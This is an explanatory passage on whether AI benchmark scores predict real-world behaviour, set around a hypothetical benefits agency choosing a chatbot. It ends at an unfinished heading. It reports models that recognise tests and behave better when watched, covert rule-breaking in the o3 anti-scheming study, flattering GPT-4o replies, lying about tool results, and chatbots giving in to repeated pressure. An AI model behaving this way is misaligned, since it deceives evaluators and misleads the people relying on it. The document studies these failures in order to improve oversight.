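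The agency can do a similar calculation for a benchmark. If the errors of 27 equally good versions are independent, the best one will score about two standard errors too high on average. At a score of 91%, that is nearly two points on a 1,000-question test and nearly six on a 100-question test. The overestimate is smaller if all the versions fail the same questions. On the shorter test, selection alone could produce A's five-point lead over B.

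Private testing also gives developers data. Using a fixed training budget, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a judge model instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results correlated at 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's. But that correlation came from models that had not necessarily been trained for ArenaHard, and it might not hold for models that were.

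The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and get the results privately. A score based on votes from before a model's release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. If a model gets a score before it is publicly available, the developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one.

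Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to a new sample. But new votes don't reveal how many versions the developer tried, which is why Singh and colleagues wanted every score published. The benefits agency should ask for the number of versions each vendor tested, all of those versions' scores, and a fresh test of the version on offer.

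### When the score becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart made the best-known observation about targets in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Economists had found a stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy. Policymakers hoped to use it to control the money supply, but it broke down. Goodhart concluded that such patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them by people trying to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular paraphrase, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

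The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a number to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's point implies that an honesty score may stop predicting honest answers, while Campbell's implies that the assistant itself may get worse, for instance because the vendor has trained it to say "I can't be sure" to everyone.

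One of Campbell's examples comes from Texarkana, where schools hired a contractor to teach struggling pupils and paid it according to their gains on a standardised test. The contractor taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

Test preparation is harder to spot when nobody teaches the actual answers. Daniel Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied an American school district that had replaced one high-stakes test with another. Average third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district introduced the new test, then recovered over the next four years. When the researchers then gave pupils the old test, the pupils scored about half a school year below the district's former level on it. Pupils had apparently learned how to do whichever test counted, without getting much better at mathematics.

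The agency can copy this check. Suppose A's vendor studies the published practice questions and raises A's score for admitting gaps on those questions from 48% to 78%. On new private questions written to the same plan, the score rises from 48% to 58%, so only a third of the improvement has carried over. With 500 private questions each time, the ten-point rise has a margin of error of about six points, so A has probably improved a little. The agency should also repeat the correctness test, because that score would fall if A had simply learned to hedge more in general.

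"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and they need different repairs. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, use four categories from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the agency's case they might be:

- **Regressional.** The agency picks the top scorer, which has probably been lucky as well as good. A new sample of questions corrects for this.
- **Extremal.** Admitting gaps goes with honesty at ordinary levels, but an assistant that admits gaps 99% of the time may just be evasive.
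- **Causal.** Honest assistants happen to use phrases such as "the rules don't say". Training an assistant to use the phrase doesn't make it honest.
- **Adversarial.** A vendor sees what the agency rewards and works to produce it as cheaply as possible.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn against diagnosing one of these from a falling correlation alone. The agency would need evidence of the mechanism, such as a record of what the vendor changed.

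### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it concludes, correctly or not, that it is being tested. It may then behave differently, even if its developer never intended that. Tests often have unrealistic details, such as a secret file left in plain view, that make them easy to recognise.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. To find out whether it recognises tests unprompted, researchers usually count how often it says it is being tested in its answer or written reasoning.

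*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) combined three measures on six open models. A judge model checked the models' output for statements of awareness. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, tested for a pattern that distinguished tests from ordinary use. The researchers also steered the models, strengthening or weakening that pattern to see whether behaviour changed. The probes did better than chance in all six models. In the Olmo models, whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training, the pattern was present in the base model. It grew stronger when the developer trained the model on example conversations and then levelled off, but the effect of steering kept growing at later stages.

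In published reports, the rate at which models voice suspicion of being tested varies with the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model did so in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, did so in roughly 7% of runs in one staged office scenario and 25% in another. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

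A stated rate of evaluation awareness may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or too high, if the judge counts remarks that merely call a scenario odd. A model may also think a situation is fictional without thinking anyone is grading it. Ulurmak and Kurban ask that claims about evaluation awareness come with the conditions, the number of cases and the scoring procedure. Without these details, the agency can't compare one vendor's 5% with another's 20%.

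Several teams have altered models' awareness of being tested to see whether their behaviour changes. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned being tested in its reasoning, and their experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common and its absence made them more common. The reduction may therefore be smaller in ordinary use.

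Anthropic used steering, which changes a model's internal activity, to suppress the patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased, but the model still compared well with earlier Claude models. Kimi K2.5 behaved much the same in both office scenarios whether or not it mentioned a test, but it may have recognised the test without saying so. Steering can also disrupt other things a model does, so careful researchers also steer in random directions and check that this changes the behaviour less.

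On this evidence, awareness of being tested sometimes makes a model look safer than it is, but there is no standard amount to subtract from a score to correct for it. The agency can't steer a commercial model, but it can take real enquiries, remove the personal details, and put them to each assistant twice, once as the claimant typed them and once as tidy numbered questions with a note that an evaluation is under way. If A admits gaps 80% of the time in the numbered version and 60% in the other, the agency should rely on the 60%. The difference could also come from the change of format, which by itself changed scores considerably in Gringras's experiments. Adding or removing only the note would help to separate the effect of awareness from the effect of format.

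### What happened when job applicants adapted

Employers have faced a version of this problem for decades. Almost any job applicant can tell how an employer would like them to answer a personality test item such as "I finish what I start". In a 2006 meta-analysis, Birkeland and colleagues found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants.

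If everyone's scores rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but a pass mark would become too easy to reach. If an employer sets a mark that half of ordinary people would reach, about 67% of applicants will reach it if their scores rise by 0.45 standard deviations. For the same reason, the agency shouldn't base its pass mark on the scores of assistants whose vendors had no reason to prepare for the test.

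The effect on prediction was smaller than many psychologists had feared. In 1996 Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss combined studies that included a scale for detecting people who describe themselves too favourably. Correcting personality scores with that scale hardly changed their correlation with job performance. Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) studied 5,266 rejected job applicants who took the same personality test again about six months later. All of them had a reason to raise their scores, but on any given scale about 5% or fewer did so by more than chance would explain.

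Critics replied that scales for detecting favourable self-description measure faking poorly, so correcting for them proves little. They also pointed out that employers hire from the top of the range of scores. If a few people exaggerate a lot, they collect there, and an employer with few vacancies will hire many of them even though the overall correlation between scores and performance has hardly changed. In an experiment by Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton (2003), scores predicted performance less well when people had an incentive to score well, especially near the top.

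The agency will buy only one assistant, so the critics' point about the top of the list matters most to it. A vendor can also prepare more thoroughly than a job applicant. Most applicants guess what the employer wants and answer once, while a vendor can run a benchmark thousands of times and retrain the model after each run. The reassuring correlations from hiring are therefore weak evidence that AI safety scores remain valid when vendors prepare for the test.

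### Secret tests and the right to challenge them

To keep vendors from preparing for the test, the agency could refuse to tell them anything about it. GSA took roughly this approach in its March 2026 draft. The June draft required the government to disclose its test data and methods only if it used the results to terminate a contract over a vendor's uncorrected breach of the Unbiased AI Principles.

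The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026), a trade group, objected in August. It accepted that vendors might build a model to pass a specific test if they knew what was in it, but argued that a contractor with no description of the test can't tell whether its product is performing as expected. The contractor might interpret the principles reasonably, spend heavily on complying, and lose the contract because officials had interpreted them differently. Vendors would raise their prices to cover the risk, and small firms might not bid. The group asked for a high-level description of the benchmarks that would be fixed when the parties signed the contract, and for a reasonable time to correct any failure.

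Secrecy also makes a test's flaws harder to find. If the agency's answer key relies on last year's earnings limit, an assistant that knows the new limit will fail, and its vendor will be unable to find out why. The danger is greater when the attribute being tested is vague. Will reports that Corynne McSherry worries a phrase such as "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for turning away vendors whose output officials dislike. Nobody outside the government could check whether a secret test had been used that way. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses similar risks with private companies that rank models while hiding some or all of their evaluation methods.

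The agency can avoid most of this conflict by withholding the questions but publishing a description of the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, takes a similar approach in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models for testing on data that NIST doesn't release, but NIST's *AITE Overview* links to a test plan for each task and states the metric and the number of trials. For example, a task on recognising public emergencies in images has 3,000 trials. NIST (2026) plans to publish results by model name, with measures of uncertainty.

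The programme is not yet much use to a benefits agency. It began with three tasks, including one on quantum devices and one on human genome data, and with results from one model. None of the tasks measures honesty or refusal. But outside organisations can supply a private dataset and a task, so an agency could eventually propose a set of benefits questions. NIST says it will accept very few new tests in the first phase.

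The benefits agency could use the same division in its own purchase:

- **Publish the specification.** Vendors should see the definitions of truthfulness, the share of questions on each benefit, the marking instructions, some sample questions and the pass mark.
- **Fix the questions in advance.** The agency can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It can then show that it didn't change the test after seeing the bids.
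- **Let outsiders check the key.** Reviewers whom the vendors accept can read the questions and answers under a confidentiality agreement.
- **Allow appeals.** A vendor that fails should see the questions its assistant got wrong and be able to dispute the key. If it wins, the agency should re-mark every bidder.
- **Retire used questions.** Anything a vendor has seen in an appeal can become a sample question for the next purchase.

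A detailed specification makes it easier for vendors to train on questions similar to those in the test. This does little harm if the training teaches the assistant to admit gaps in the housing rules, as the agency wants. But the assistant may learn only to recognise the style of the questions, so the agency should leave some of the test's wordings and situations out of the published samples.

Private questions also stop being private when the agency puts them to an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor receives every question. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts that users send to those models. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep test questions or train on them, but the agency would struggle to detect a breach.

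*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in cryptographically secure environments, which could in principle hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. Until agencies can buy something like this, the benefits agency should use each private question in only one round of bids and budget for writing new ones.

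## Checking whether scores predict behaviour in use

Suppose the agency keeps its questions private, no vendor prepares for them, and C still admits gaps more often than A or B. Claimants benefit only if C also invents fewer rules on the website. Psychologists use the term *criterion* for the outcome a score is supposed to predict. They check the prediction by following up people who have taken the test. An employer might test a hundred new clerks, wait a year, and correlate the scores with supervisors' ratings of the clerks.

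The agency could do the same with assistants already in use. Suppose ten other agencies each use a different one. The benefits agency puts its test questions to all ten assistants, and each of the other agencies provides 1,000 conversations drawn at random. Caseworkers who haven't seen the scores then count the conversations in which the assistant invented a rule.

Complaints are a poor criterion here, although they would be cheaper to collect. A claimant who hears a false rule usually doesn't know it is false, and an assistant that agrees with everybody may get the fewest complaints.

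Ten systems is also a very small sample. If test scores and good behaviour correlated at 0.50 across the ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.19 to 0.86, so the test might predict behaviour very well or not at all. With forty systems, the interval would run from 0.22 to 0.70.

### Why buyers rarely have this evidence

There may not be forty assistants for benefits questions, and those that exist may change during the study. If a vendor replaces the model halfway through the follow-up, the outcome is measured on a different assistant from the one that was scored.

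Behaviour in use can change even when the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical kind varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between that model and the next. They note that changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. Still, a buyer who follows up for only one week could get a very misleading criterion for checking the scores.

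Most of the records are private too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them. The benefits agency can reserve the right to read its own assistant's conversations, but not those of anyone else's assistant.

Finally, nobody sees how the rejected systems would have behaved. If every agency refuses assistants that score below 80%, the follow-up includes none of them. Statisticians call this *range restriction*, and it usually makes a test look less useful than it is. Among assistants that all scored between 80% and 91%, differences in honesty are small, and other influences, such as the quality of the search tool, can easily hide a trend that would have been clearer across a wider range of scores.

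### Correcting for the systems nobody bought

The usual correction needs the correlation r among the systems that someone observed, and the ratio u, which is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among the observed ones:

corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

If r is 0.20 and scores are 1.5 times as spread out among all the candidates, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √1.05, or about 0.29.

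The formula assumes that the systems were accepted or rejected on this score alone, and that the straight-line trend among the accepted systems continues among the rejected ones. Checking the second assumption requires putting some of the rejected systems into use. The correction also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. With forty systems, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.12 to 0.48, and applying the formula to both ends widens the interval to −0.18 to 0.63.

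Researchers can also easily correct too much. When they combine many studies of hiring tests, they often don't know u for each study, so they borrow typical values from studies that reported it. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined the common ways of doing this and concluded that they often over-correct substantially. The problem is worst for *concurrent* studies, in which an employer gives the test to existing staff. Those people weren't hired through the test, so their scores are usually almost as spread out as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues recommend not correcting such studies unless there is a credible value of u. They still think hiring tests are useful, but much less predictive than psychologists had believed.

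Some psychologists dispute this advice, and leaving out a needed correction makes the test look less predictive than it is. But the follow-up of ten assistants would be a concurrent study, and the other agencies chose their assistants before the test existed, probably for reasons only loosely related to it. If the true ratio were 1.05, an observed correlation of 0.20 should be corrected to 0.21, but a vendor that borrowed a ratio of 1.5 would report 0.29. The agency should ask for the uncorrected correlation and the scores from which the vendor calculated u.

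### What happened when employers bought honesty by score

Employers have tried for decades to select for honesty using *integrity tests*, which are questionnaires about such things as applicants' attitudes to theft and whether they have ever stolen from an employer. These tests are the closest precedent for the agency's purchase, and there is a large body of follow-up research on them.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, combined 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points. They estimated that integrity tests correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), conducted a new meta-analysis of 104 studies, partly because the earlier research relied heavily on unpublished data from the companies that sell the tests.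 Their estimates were lower and varied with who had done each study and how it measured the outcome.

| Outcome | Source of the evidence | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Studies by test publishers | 0.27 |
| Job performance | Studies by others | 0.12 |
| Theft, absence and similar misconduct | Employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Theft, absence and similar misconduct | Other people's reports | 0.11 |
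| Theft, absence and similar misconduct | Employers' records | 0.15 |

The correlation was more than twice as high in publishers' studies as in other studies. Critics of the 2012 analysis pointed out that this gap could have causes other than publishers hiding bad results, such as publishers having access to better data. They also complained that the analysis covered only part of the available research and counted some scales that weren't integrity tests. In a reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues said that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their inclusion criteria.

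The two sides therefore averaged quite different sets of studies, and an outsider can't tell which set was better. Even if nobody cheated, the gap is a good reason for buyers to ask who ran a validation study.

The figures for misconduct seem more useful to the agency. Integrity tests predicted what people said about their own misconduct (0.42) far better than what other people reported (0.15). Someone who admits to small thefts on one questionnaire will probably admit to them on another, and someone who lies on the first may well lie on the second, so 0.42 may be too high. Employers' records miss every theft that nobody detected, so 0.15 may be too low. But a vendor that validates its honesty benchmark against a second benchmark, marked by the same judge model, is doing something much closer to checking a test against self-reports than against other people's reports.

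*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report on the 1993 research, found that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than they predicted theft. This result came only from studies that had tested job applicants and followed them up, and it excluded self-reports. A test of an assistant's honesty might likewise predict general carelessness better than it predicts the one failure that costs claimants their rent.

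### Systems that tested well and did badly later

Epic, a company that sells medical records software, offered a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. The score is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

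The model's accuracy at the hospitals where Epic had tested it did not predict its accuracy at a different hospital. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a reasonable defence of the product, but it also means that hospitals could not use the published accuracy to predict how the model would perform without tuning.

The best-documented case involving a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests of behaviour had generally looked good before the launch, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but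 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results from users, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

A missing test was part of the problem, but the trial with users was also misleading, even though it was a kind of criterion evidence, with real people using the real product. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the trial partly favoured the same behaviour that the training had rewarded. The agency could repeat this mistake by putting a "Was this helpful?" button under each answer and treating the result as a measure of honesty. An assistant that told everyone they were entitled to housing benefit would get high ratings, even though its answer would be false for many of them.

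Sometimes people get poor results with a model that does well when tested alone. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was no better than the people without them. Many had left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. Simulations in which another model played the patient did not reproduce these failures.

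The symptoms were invented and newer models have replaced all three, so the gap may be smaller today. The same problem could easily affect benefits claims. A caseworker writing a test question will mention that the claimant is a full-time student, knowing that it matters, but a real claimant may leave it out. The agency should therefore watch some real claimants use each assistant, and check what they decide to do as well as whether the assistant's answers were correct.

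### Voting questions and the web interface

The 2026 US midterm elections provided a test unusually close to the agency's own problem, because voting rules, like benefit rules, vary from place to place and change often. A consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services questions that voters commonly ask, using wording from Google's search suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten.

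The services also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An agency that looked only at wrong answers would miss this.

In October, Anthropic, which makes Claude, described its work on political bias, misuse and directing people to accurate voting information in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). It reported that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations. After the election, its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had remained rare and that the safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. These reports are compatible with the nonprofit's figures, because a low rate of misuse is no evidence that answers give the right registration deadline, and an answer can link to a reliable source and still state the wrong date.

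Anthropic also objected that part of the study had used Claude's developer interface (API), where some of its safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), published the day before the election.

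Anthropic's point matters to someone judging what voters saw, and the nonprofit would have to publish its comparison to answer it fully. But a vendor that builds an assistant for the benefits agency on a model like Claude will normally use the API, so it can't count on safeguards that exist only on the developer's own website. If the API answers are worse, those are the answers that should worry the agency.

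NPR also ran a small test in which it asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporter added that the user was in a hurry, most gave way, and after two or three prompts four of the five had listed candidates. A benchmark that counted refusals to a single prompt would have given all five a perfect score, but that score would not have predicted their behaviour over a whole conversation. The same might happen when a claimant keeps asking.

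OpenAI objected that the reporter was trying to provoke a particular answer and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic found that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of its US conversations. NPR showed that the refusals were weak, but its test can't show how many voters got a list.

### Being right once and being right every time

A model with a high average score can also fail in ways that users will encounter. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and grouped the prompts into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

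This is a second test rather than a record of use, and it deliberately targets models' weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Models will be more dependable than this on ordinary easy questions, especially written ones.

The agency needs to know whether a system's errors are independent or concentrated on the same few questions. Suppose system A gets 97% of questions right and a claimant needs four answers to complete a claim. If the errors are independent, only about 88.5% of claimants will get four right answers. If A always fails on the same few questions, more claimants will get through without an error, but those who ask about, say, foster children will be misled every time. The average is 97% in both cases, so the agency has to repeat questions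 and vary their wording to tell the two apart.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

One failure refutes a general rule such as "if users like it in a trial, it is safe to launch". A well-documented failure also helps the next buyer by showing which part of the argument was wrong. Buyers have reason to distrust approval ratings because of OpenAI's account, and to include real people in trials because of the medical study.

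But these five cases became well known because something went wrong. Sepsis models and chatbot updates that work as expected seldom make the news, so the cases don't show how often such systems fail. Also, only the ChatGPT update went wrong in front of ordinary users; the other cases come from a hospital's check on past records, an experiment, and tests by outsiders.

To measure how often predictions are correct, someone has to list them before seeing the outcomes, then count both the correct and the incorrect ones. OpenAI has done roughly this for some of its own models.

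### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. They take a real ChatGPT conversation, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model marks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same judge marks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the share of bad ones with the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

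The team compared its forecasts with Challenging Prompts, an ordinary safety benchmark that OpenAI publishes in its system cards. It consists of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The team used each method to predict whether each of nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common with each of three new models, for a total of 27 predictions per method.

| | Right, out of all 27 | Right, out of the 13 where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times |
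|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 16 | 7 |
| Deployment simulation | 20 | 12 |

Seven correct predictions out of 13 is about what chance would produce, but this count is slightly unfair to the benchmark. The benchmark recorded no failures by any model on extremist content, so it made no prediction in three cases, which the team counted as wrong. On the other ten large changes, the benchmark was right seven times and the simulation nine times.

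A benchmark score for a single category can lead a buyer to expect a much bigger improvement than users get. For help with non-violent crimes, which would include benefit fraud, the unsafe rate on the benchmark fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. In real conversations, it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

The simulation closely predicted how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. This failure matters for any assistant with a search tool. GPT-5.2 had done it in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The team settled on this forecast after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at its real conversations, so no buyer could have used it. With a forecast this close before a launch, an agency would have warning that the rate was about to triple.

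Forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 across 60 pairs, with rates on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the paper's published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, but simply using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87.

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed. The results didn't support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not more accurate on average. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a forecast is most needed, and was closer for 8 of those 11. For 6 of 9 kinds of forbidden content, it was also closer than numerical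 forecasts based on the benchmark, but the team doesn't treat this result as confirmed because they corrected an error after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors, including this one, seem to have come from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. In a separate experiment on coding agents, the team made simulated tools more realistic until a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time. That is encouraging for assistants that use tools, although a simulation that passes as real may still give inaccurate forecasts.

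The forecast could also look more accurate than it was, because the same judge model marked the simulated and the real replies, and any lie it tends to overlook would be missing from both. The ChatGPT data left out business customers and the API, the channels a benefits agency would use. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own models, which put it in a similar position to the publishers of integrity tests. To its credit, the team published the failed hypothesis and the 21-fold miss. Another strength is that the model was far less likely to treat realistic prompts as a test.

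Outsiders can try something similar with public data. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024, to estimate rates of misbehaviour for five OpenAI models. Across all categories and models, the estimates correlated with real rates at 0.65. They also ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour, which is closer to what a buyer needs, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. These results are evidence that outsiders can tell which model will behave better, though they cover only five models from one developer. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest, probably because the volunteers' chats contain little such work.

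Sheahan and Carroll then gave WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (0.97). But Petri's scores come from invented scenarios, so this result shows only that the two tests agree. For the other developers' models, no outsider could compare either ranking with what users had experienced.

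### A forecast for the benefits website

The agency has years of real enquiries, which most outsiders lack. It could take 3,000 of them at random, remove the personal details, and have A, B and C each write the next reply, using the search tool and rules they would have on the website. A sample of that size gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations. Caseworkers, or a judge model whose marking they have checked, would count the invented rules. Before signing anything, the agency would record a forecast for each assistant, such as "B will invent a rule in 2% of replies".

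Old enquiries can go out of date quickly. In the one-week sample that Anthropic published in October, 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, compared with more than 5% on Election Day. A forecast of voting errors per conversation based on the earlier sample would have been about ten times too low for Election Day, even if Claude's accuracy on each question had stayed the same. The agency should expect similar jumps when benefit rates change and forecast each type of question separately so that it can reweight the forecasts.

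After the launch, caseworkers would mark a fresh random sample in the same way. If B's forecast was 2% and the real rate is 6%, the agency has reason to look for the cause, perhaps a search tool that returns old pages. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use. The caseworkers should therefore also note problems nobody thought to forecast.

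This will test the forecast for only one assistant, because the agency will buy only one. The agency could learn more by running two finalists for a month before the award, sending each a random half of the enquiries and having staff check the answers before claimants see them. It could also agree with other agencies to use the same questions and marking rules and to share the results, including those for assistants they later dropped. Ten such agencies would have ten pairs of scores and outcomes, enough for a first, very rough correlation.

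## Checking fairness to vendors and to the people served

A forecast that is right on average can still be badly wrong for one vendor or one group of claimants. A judge model may score B's answers too high because B runs on a model from the same developer. C's score may come from questions in English and reveal little about how well it answers someone who asks in Spanish. American employers, schools and courts have argued about unfair tests since the 1960s, and a buyer can learn from the definitions of fairness and the remedies they tried, including the ones that failed.

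### What the test has to do with the job

The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that only white employees had held. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. A vice president testified that the company had expected the requirements to improve the workforce, but nobody had properly studied whether they were related to job performance, and employees who had never met them were performing satisfactorily.

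In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. If a requirement screened out a group, the employer had to show that it was related to the job, even if the employer had good intentions. The Court wrote that a test has to show how well someone would do the particular job, rather than how able they are in general.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, and three other federal agencies turned this into detailed rules, announced in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978). Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). If an employer hires 50% of one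 group's applicants and 30% of another's, the second group's rate is 60% of the first's, which is below the threshold. The employer then has to justify the test and consider suitable alternatives, though the low ratio doesn't prove that the test is unfair.

The guidelines may not last. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its version, with a final rule projected for November, although this would not affect how other agencies apply theirs. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was at the White House for review in October. The law firm Husch Blackwell describes a Justice Department opinion that treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", and a reply from former agency leaders who object to that standard. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor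 Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal test for an AI screening tool should be the same as for any other, namely whether it measures what the job requires.

That dispute is about who has to produce the evidence when an employer rejects people. The benefits agency can settle this for its own purchase by asking every vendor how the honesty score relates to answering benefits questions. If nobody can explain the relationship, the agency, like Duke Power, has a requirement that sounds sensible but no study to support it.

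### Two definitions of a fair test

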